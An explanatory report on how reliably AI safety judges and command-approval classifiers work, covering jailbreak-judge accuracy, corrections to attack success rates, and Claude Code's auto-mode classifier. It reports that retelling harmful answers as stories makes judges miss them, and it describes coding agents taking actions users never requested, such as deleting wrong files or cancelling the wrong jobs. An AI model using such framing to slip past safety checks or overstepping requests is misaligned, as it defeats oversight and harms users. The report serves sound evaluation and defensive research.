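To divide cases between people and a classifier, or to interpret a model's attack success rate, you need to know how often the classifier is right. Researchers measure this by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of answers, and the result depends heavily on the sample. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, comes with a classifier that judges whether a model's answer is harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that this classifier agreed with human labels on 90% of 596 answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured 83% agreement on 100 answers from another collection. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues), the classifier was right on 45% to 58% of answers to unaltered harmful requests, depending on the model that wrote them, where guessing would have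 given 50%.

Gao's 596 answers are the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate this classifier, so they probably suit it. The answers in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues came from other models and from attacks that can distort a model's writing, a clear case of distribution shift. The audit also left out most of the easy cases, which lowered the scores independently of that shift.

### The largest audit

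Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to trying thousands of randomly altered versions of a request. One judge scored every answer. People then used a five-point scale to label 6,642 of the answers it had flagged, with three or more counting as harmful. Four other judges scored the same answers. On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, many of the judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

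Moving the threshold would not have made the judges reliable. For one judge and one model, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attack methods. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The paper reports that humans labeled 1,437 answers harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports fewer answers at each step up the harm scale. If so, only 22% of the first judge's flags in this sample were correct.

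The researchers labelled only flagged answers because most attacks fail, and reading thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. The audit therefore can't measure any judge's overall miss rate, and it overstates the other judges' hit rates if they tend to miss the same harmful answers as the judge that did the flagging.

The selection has a larger effect on false alarms, because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the audit. Suppose the first judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and a second judge wrongly flags 40% of those but only 1% of the rest. The second judge's overall false-alarm rate is about 3%, but an audit like this one would record 40%. "Close to a coin flip" therefore describes how judges perform on answers that one of them has already flagged, and they would do much better on a stream full of plain refusals. The finding still matters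 for published attack success rates, because those rates count only flagged answers.

### The same answers under different judges

Gao's study, which has no such filter, compared the HarmBench classifier with three general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. Three people had labelled each answer, and the majority vote set its final label. The false-alarm rates and the last column below follow from the precision and recall Gao reports.

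| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Answers it calls harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 65% | 13% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17% | 1% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 6% | 1% | 89% | 3% |

A paper could therefore report an attack success rate of 53% or 3% for identical answers, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B, the judge with the highest precision, missed 83% of the harmful answers, so high precision is no reason to trust a low success rate. Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted judges, but his evidence is thin because the three prompted models are small, he didn't tune their instructions, and the test set was built for the classifier they were compared with.

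Eiras and colleagues changed the style of the answers and kept the judges fixed. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as formal news or as stories. A human labelled the rewritten answers afresh and agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of them. Bullet points made little difference to the judges, but stories made a large one:

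| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, as stories | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With only 50 harmful answers, the two-point change in LLaMA Guard's miss rate is a single answer, which is too small to be meaningful. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18, which is hard to attribute to chance. By these figures, it would have labeled 55% of the original answers harmful, but only 39% of the same answers retold as stories. A developer who happened to train a model to write more narratively could therefore report a sizeable safety improvement even if the model was no safer.

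Commercial and open-source testing tools have the same weakness. Garak, an open-source program, sends prepared attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. It judges success mostly by searching the answers for keywords and other fixed patterns. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of Garak's attack categories on three models and had a language model, Grok-4.1, judge the same answers. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of cases in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the cases in six.

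When two evaluators disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, Erez and colleagues used a third evaluator, GPT-5.2, which agreed with Grok on 89% of the answers in the 22 categories and with Garak's rules on 72%. This comparison could favour Grok, because two language models may share mistakes that a keyword rule doesn't make. The first author also labelled 200 answers himself and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring, but the labels came from only one person. In four of the 22 categories, Garak's rules agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did, so replacing every rule with a language model would have made some measurements worse.

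Adding more judges may not improve on a single good one. In the scanner study, a majority vote of three language models agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88% of answers, slightly less than Grok alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on a general language task and found that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, because the judges' errors were correlated, as described in the section on theory. Schwinn and colleagues also found correlated errors in judging safety. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time, and on some requests nearly all the judges chose the wrong label.

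### When two success rates can be compared

Most readers of an attack success rate want to compare it with another to learn which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a comparison is sound when the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and are valid measurements of those quantities.

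Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new attack had 392 answers per request and counted as successful if the best of them was harmful, while the older one had a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The researchers then sent unaltered requests, 50 times each, to a model that a large comparison had ranked among the safest. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, while the best attack in that comparison had scored 88%. The two figures come from slightly different judges, but they suggest that much of that attack's apparent strength came from the number of tries.

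The more times a request is tried, the more likely a judge is to raise a false alarm on it. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each answer. After 100 tries per request, the judge will have flagged at least one answer for about 63% of requests. One method in Schwinn and colleagues' audit made up to 10,000 tries per request. On one model, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

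They advise evaluators to collect several flagged answers per request rather than stop at the first. This raises the chance that at least one is truly harmful, but a person still needs to read them, because a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 100 of 10,000 answers from a perfectly safe model. Reading them is often practical because one truly harmful answer is enough to show that an attack worked on a request, so the reader can stop at the first one they find.

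The second condition, valid measurement, can fail because of the test's requests, before the judge scores any responses. One published test has ten "harmful" requests about political activities that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The test wrongly counts a model as unsafe for answering those two.

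A comparison of two systems can also fail because the judge makes different errors on each. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems with equal accuracy. In an example from the same paper, two systems are both unsafe in 50% of cases, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge flags 76% of unsafe cases and 16% of safe cases on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

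If a judge's error rates differ between two systems, it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose 20% of system A's answers and 12% of system B's are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers from each. It also wrongly flags 5% of A's safe answers and 20% of B's, perhaps because B discusses dangerous topics at length before declining to help. The judge then flags 22% of A's answers and about 28% of B's, so B appears less safe than A.

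| System | Truly unsafe | False-alarm rate | Measured unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| B | 12% | 20% | 28% |

A buyer who trusted the measured rates would choose the more dangerous system. A larger test set would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong choice, because the error doesn't come from chance.

Sampling error adds uncertainty beyond the judge's mistakes, and papers often omit it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 42% to 58%, even with a perfect judge.

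### Correcting a measured rate

Someone who knows a judge's error rates can undo their effect. With h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, rearranging the first section's formula for the reported unsafe share gives

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

If a judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 20% of safe ones, and it flags 30% of all answers, the true unsafe rate is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 14%. More than half of the flagged answers were safe. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is one of several recent papers that apply it to LLM judges.

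The judge's error rates must be measured on the system under test. Given each system's own false-alarm rate, the formula recovers the correct figures of 20% for system A and 12% for system B. If the evaluator used the average false-alarm rate of 12.5% for both, the formula would give 12% for A and 21% for B, which is as misleading as the raw figures. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that papers report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack.

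The formula also works only if the judge is clearly better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that h must exceed f, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the two are close. If a judge is right 57% of the time on a balanced set, h and f differ by only 14 points, so an error of one point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by about seven. If the measured rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative, usually because the error rates were measured on a different kind of case.

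Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both use a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the cases the judge missed. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's table, it lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% from human labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate stays at about 8% because that judge's problem was misses, which Gao acknowledges the correction doesn't fix. Precision also changes with the base rate, so precision measured on a successful attack will overcorrect or undercorrect the rate for a weaker one.

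Every such correction needs human labels, which an evaluator could instead use alone to estimate the true rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when using the judge as well is worthwhile. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers in the 30% example. Those labels alone estimate the true rate of 14% to within about 5 points either way, with 95% confidence. If the evaluator uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, and then corrects the rate the judge reports on a practically unlimited number of answers, the margin grows to about 8 points.

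Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers must be right more than 85% of the time to improve on using the human labels alone, even when half the answers are unsafe. When one in ten is unsafe, the required accuracy is about 93%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition, though one did on an easier benchmark. These benchmarks test answer quality, and a safety judge could do better or worse.

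The margin of error also depends on how the evaluator divides the labels between safe and unsafe answers. In the 30% example, almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most answers are safe. If the evaluator had labelled 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, the margin would have been about 10 points. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to see which error rate contributes more uncertainty, then using the remaining labels to estimate that rate.

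The correction is more attractive when an evaluator can reuse old labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a language model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It lists as a limitation that this assumes constant error rates across all the pairs. The base rate can still vary under that assumption, which is useful when one model is much safer than another. But Eiras and colleagues' stories changed the error rates without changing the base rate, so an evaluator of safety judges should check a fresh sample before reusing one model's labels for another.

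### Combining a few human labels with many judged answers

An evaluator with a fresh sample can use the judge in a way that is almost always at least as good as ignoring it. The method, prediction-powered inference, takes the human labels as the estimate and uses the judge only to correct for luck in which answers the people happened to label:

estimate = human rate in the sample + (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

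Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 answers as unsafe. People label a random 200 of them and find 15% unsafe, while the judge flags 32% of the same 200. The sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious answers, since the judge's rate is 2 points higher there than overall. Subtracting those 2 points from the human rate of 15% gives an estimate of 13% for all 10,000 answers. The judge's tendency to overstate harm cancels out because it affects both of the judge's rates equally.

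A weak judge would add noise, so a refined version multiplies the term in brackets by a weight. At a weight of zero the evaluator uses only the human labels, and the method chooses whichever weight gives the smallest variance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the resulting gain. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The human labels then count as if there were more of them, by a factor of

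1 / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labelled share))

The variance falls by about a quarter when the correlation is 0.5 and only a small share of answers is labelled, so 200 labels give about the same precision as 265 would otherwise. The paper's rule of thumb is a squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.4, which in its setting gave the precision of about 1.5 times as many labels.

The judge in the 30% example has a correlation of about 0.53 with the truth. With the same 200 random labels, the three methods compare as follows:

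| Method | Margin around the true 14% (95%) |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | about ±8 points |
| Human labels alone | about ±5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | about ±4 points |

The gain depends on how well the judge correlates with human labels. By Gao's figures, the HarmBench classifier had a correlation of about 0.81 with the human majority on his 596 answers, which would cut the variance by about two-thirds. The weakest prompted judge had a correlation of about 0.15, which would cut it by 2%. A judge that performs near chance, as many did in Schwinn and colleagues' audit, would add almost nothing but do little harm, because its weight would fall close to zero.

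The method requires people to label a random sample of the answers being measured. Lee and colleagues show that it gives wrong estimates if the labels come from a set with a different base rate. Suppose the judge from the 30% example were checked on a labelled set that was half unsafe. It would overstate harm by only 5 points there, because its misses would offset many of its false alarms. Subtracting those 5 points from the measured 30% would give 25%, but the true rate is 14%. The error-rate correction would still give 14%, as long as the judge's hit and false-alarm rates were the same in both sets.

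An evaluator who can collect a few hundred new human labels for each system should therefore use prediction-powered inference. An evaluator who has only old labels has to use the error-rate correction and assume that the judge's error rates have not changed.

### Errors and disagreements in the human labels

All of these methods treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes. When unsafe answers are rare, even a few mistakes can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, a judge labels every answer correctly, and a person mislabels 5% of the safe answers and 5% of the unsafe ones. The person will then call about 95 answers unsafe, and half of these will actually be safe. Measured against this person's labels, the perfect judge appears to catch only 50% of unsafe answers. If three people label each answer and err independently, their majority label is wrong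 less than 1% of the time, and the judge appears to catch about 88%.

Label errors probably don't explain the judges' poor results in Schwinn and colleagues' audit. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz to label the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. If 5% of all the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still have scored about 90% on a balanced set, far above the reported 57% or 53%.

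A more plausible partial explanation is that the judges and the labellers defined harmful answers differently. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers judged whether the model had tried to comply, so they labelled an answer harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, or if it was partial and full of warnings. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with many of these labels even if it read every answer correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that studies seldom state precisely what counts as success, and a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until they do.

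A judge may not follow a definition of safety written into its instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new contextual information and altered definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe. A company whose policy is unusually strict or permissive should test its judge against labels from people who know the policy.

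Sometimes there is no single right label. Beyer and colleagues argue that no definition of harm is universally valid, citing questions about drugs that are illegal in only some countries. They propose restricting test sets to content that most developers consider harmful. This makes comparisons fairer but removes the borderline cases, which a judge in live use will still have to classify. Similarly, *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a subset of 41 requests on which the judges' average accuracy rises to 70%. The researchers chose those requests because the judges had done well on them, so the figure is probably optimistic. A model could also be safe on those requests and unsafe on the rest.

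The alternative is to keep the disagreement in the data. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that variation among human labels is not always noise that more labelling would remove. Suppose that 60% of qualified people would call a certain answer harmful. The majority of a three-person panel would vote "harmful" about 65% of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the first one's label. A judge that calls the answer harmless agrees with 40% of qualified people, but it would be marked wrong if the first panel's majority voted "harmful". If evaluators publish the individual votes, readers can separately count the judge's errors on answers where people agreed, which are the clearest evidence against it.

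## Approving a coding agent's commands: one classifier under several tests

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks a coding agent's commands so the user doesn't have to. Researchers have compared this classifier with people, attacked it, and tried it on ambiguous everyday requests. The results look contradictory, because it missed about 6% of dangerous actions in one test and 81% in another. Most of the difference comes from which actions the researchers chose, so a miss rate means little without a description of the test.

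### Two stages

Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. A command that passes it runs at once. If the filter flags a command, the second stage rereads the same material with instructions to reason carefully, and it can cancel the flag. Anthropic measured the filter alone and the full system on actions from its own employees' sessions and on invented attempts to send confidential data outside:

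| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 from real use) | Unsafe actions missed (52 from real use) | Unsafe actions missed (1,000 invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Both stages must flag a command to block it, so adding the second stage can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and, on the real cases, 11% of the correct flags. The likelihood ratio of a block rose from 11 to about 200. If 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe, as in the earlier example, the second stage avoids roughly 800 false alarms in 10,000 actions and lets about one more unsafe action through. It is worth adding unless that unsafe action does more harm than 800 false alarms.

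False alarms also limit how long the agent can work alone, because auto mode returns control to the user after twenty blocks in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an entirely harmless session would reach that limit after about 235 commands on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The first stage alone would therefore be poorly suited to hours of unattended work.

The 17% miss rate is 9 cases out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action at the time or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that went unnoticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions as people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

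In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Sometimes the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

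Past approvals are also doubtful evidence of consent because the user may simply have been tired of the prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. For this reason, they warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

The classifier also has less information than the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its command, and removes the output of earlier commands because an attacker could hide instructions there. Including this material made the classifier worse on Anthropic's set of real unsafe actions. But without it, the classifier can't check some relevant facts. For example, if the agent looks up a list of running jobs and proposes to cancel one, the classifier can't check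 whether that job belongs to the user.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of command prompts, and it takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 1 in 1,000 were unsafe. Users do reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its commands, but they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

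Users' settings are more informative. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Without the classifier, commands in those sessions would run unchecked.

Developers report the same habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code didn't reliably carry over to commands. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The heaviest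 users may both hear of more incidents and approve more commands, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Prompts can fail even when people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, for example because it only named a script to run. A classifier can check actions that would otherwise run without review, but if it judges the same text a user would see, it faces the same problem of missing information.

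### One planted command per tester

To compare the classifier directly with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

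The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
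| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

This is a rare measurement of how often people and a safety classifier make the same errors. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if each tester's command were a separate case. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, because the 116 misses could then come from a handful of texts.

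The second check therefore added less than you would expect from its own hit rate, as the theory of correlated errors predicts. If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Giving testers the final say would have stopped only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13%, if testers had treated the classifier's flags exactly as they treated ordinary prompts. A warning that the classifier had objected would probably have made them more careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

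Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the gap between the testers and the classifier, because testers already missed about five in six dangerous commands near the beginning. The rarity of dangerous commands may also have contributed, since people miss more targets in visual search when targets are rare.

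The experiment measured only one kind of error, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3%, as users in general do, a refusal had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, so they weren't clicking entirely at random. After 50 prompts, the ratio would have been less than 2.

It is uncertain how well the figures carry over to ordinary work. The testers weren't protecting their own files and lost nothing by approving a bad command, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. A developer with access to a customer database has more reason to read commands before approving them. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and an agent's real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

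### People who caught more

Another experiment shows how much the setting matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions and completed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

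That is more than four times the hit rate of Anthropic's testers. But the prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the session took about 11 minutes. A programmer who sees one dangerous command after fifty routine ones has a much harder job. The two rates also measure different things, because some participants may have welcomed actions they hadn't requested. Most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example.

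In a second group, a language model checked each action beforehand and asked the participant only about the doubtful ones. It referred all 7 of the unrequested actions and 3 of the 11 required ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, and 96.9% of the required actions went ahead. Automatically blocking every referred action would have stopped all 7 unrequested actions, but also the 3 required ones. Compared with automatic blocking, human review let most of those required actions through but gave up nearly half of the protection. That trade makes sense for a lounge pass but probably not for a production database.

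A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. 81% of their choices were "ask", so they still had to decide when prompted. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve each action. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for this group.

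### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

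These are shares of flagged sessions, and flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, including 100 with serious unrequested harm, all of which the safety systems flagged. If the systems also flagged 1,490 other manual sessions and 4,070 other auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% with no difference in harm. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often simply because they run longer. It would be more informative to compare the number of harmful sessions as a share of all sessions, or per thousand commands.

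The users also chose their mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is just as good at preventing them. The grading model could also distort the comparison if it judged the two kinds of session differently. The 6.3% and 2.4% are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a particular user switched modes.

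Gusto's block rate is also weak evidence that the classifier prevents harm. The classifier blocked at least one command in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and 26 commands per session, about 10% of sessions would include at least one block even if every command were harmless. Someone would have to read the blocks to find out how many prevented harm.

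### Deliberately ambiguous requests

The least favourable results come from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target often wasn't. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also listed similar jobs that the agent had to leave alone. The requests varied in how precise they were, how many targets they could cover, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised.

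The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labelled each one by the rule, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The results differ greatly by task:

| Task | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Likelihood ratio of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 | 4.5 |
| Deleting code branches | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 1.1 |
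| Restarting services | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 | 0.8 |
| Deleting stored files | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All tasks | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 0.96 |

Overall, the classifier missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. A block was almost no evidence that an action was unsafe, since 55% of the blocked actions were unsafe, compared with 56% of all actions. Blocks were useful evidence in job cancellation, where 71% of the blocked actions were unsafe, compared with 36% of all job cancellation actions.

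The overall ratio depends heavily on one task, deleting stored files, which accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the ratio would be about 1.8. Some of the other ratios are based on very few cases, so their order is uncertain. Service restarts, for example, included only four unsafe actions.

Part of the problem is that auto mode, to save time, allows some kinds of action without consulting the classifier, and more than a third of the actions in this test were of those kinds. But the classifier did little better on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, which again gives a ratio slightly below 1.

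The classifier blocked commands more often on live systems than on test systems, both rightly and wrongly. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. This resembles the effect of a lower blocking threshold, with no better ability to tell authorised targets from others.

Ji and colleagues also measured how often the agent finished the task without touching anything it should have left alone, which is the result that matters to a user. It did so in 42 of 128 tasks (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) with no permission checks. Each task ran only once, so chance could easily produce the difference. With auto mode, the agent succeeded in five more service-restart tasks and one fewer file-deletion task. In job cancellation, where auto mode's blocks were most informative, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 tasks either way. Blocking a wrong action prevents some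 harm but doesn't tell the agent which job the user meant.

### Why the miss rates differ

None of these figures contradicts the others, because each describes a different set of unsafe actions. The table adds a two-week trial by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted invented attacks into real records of agents' work:

| Unsafe actions | Missed by the classifier |
|---|---|
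| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 tests with clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the request | 17% |
| 142 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |

The classifier did worst where authorised and unauthorised actions looked most alike. Sending a password file to an unknown website is suspicious in almost any session, but cancelling a job is fine or harmful depending on whose job it is, and the classifier often lacks the information to determine this. Ambiguous requests are also where the classifier is most prone to the error Anthropic had already identified as the main one, misjudging what the user had agreed to.

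The false-alarm rates differ for the same reason. Most commands in ordinary programming are plainly harmless, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the safe actions in Anthropic's sample. In the ambiguous tasks, even the safe actions involved deleting, cancelling or restarting something.

A user's miss rate depends on the mix of unsafe actions in their work. If one in ten resembled those in the ambiguous tasks and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the classifier would miss about 23% of the unsafe actions. With an even mix, it would miss about 49%. Neither study estimates the mix. A team that mostly writes code in its own repository can expect a lower miss rate than one that asks its agents to tidy up shared servers.

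Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version of the classifier. Anthropic later gave it more context, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo's trial guided some of these improvements, and the miss rate on its attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the gain wasn't limited to familiar examples. However, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the new version, which may catch more attacks partly because it blocks more commands of every kind.

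### When the text of a command isn't enough

It is hard to tell what some commands will do from their text. A standard command to rebuild a program may delete temporary files in one project and the program's source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 such dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.

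A stricter threshold can't help in such a case because it would block the matching harmless commands just as often, but more information can. The researchers built an approver that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then judges a record of what the command did. When it replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, it blocked 62.7% of the dangerous commands and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

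On SABER, a broader benchmark with several hundred tasks, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. But the agent safely completed only 44.0% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 57.4% without approval. For each harmful outcome avoided, nearly three fewer tasks were completed safely, so this version of auto mode was worth using only if a harmful outcome was about three times as bad as an unfinished task.

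These results come from the developers of a competing approver, who also built the tasks with twins. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and a different company's model as the agent, so the rates don't describe the product Anthropic sells. The ratio of 1, however, should hold for any approver that receives the same text in both cases.

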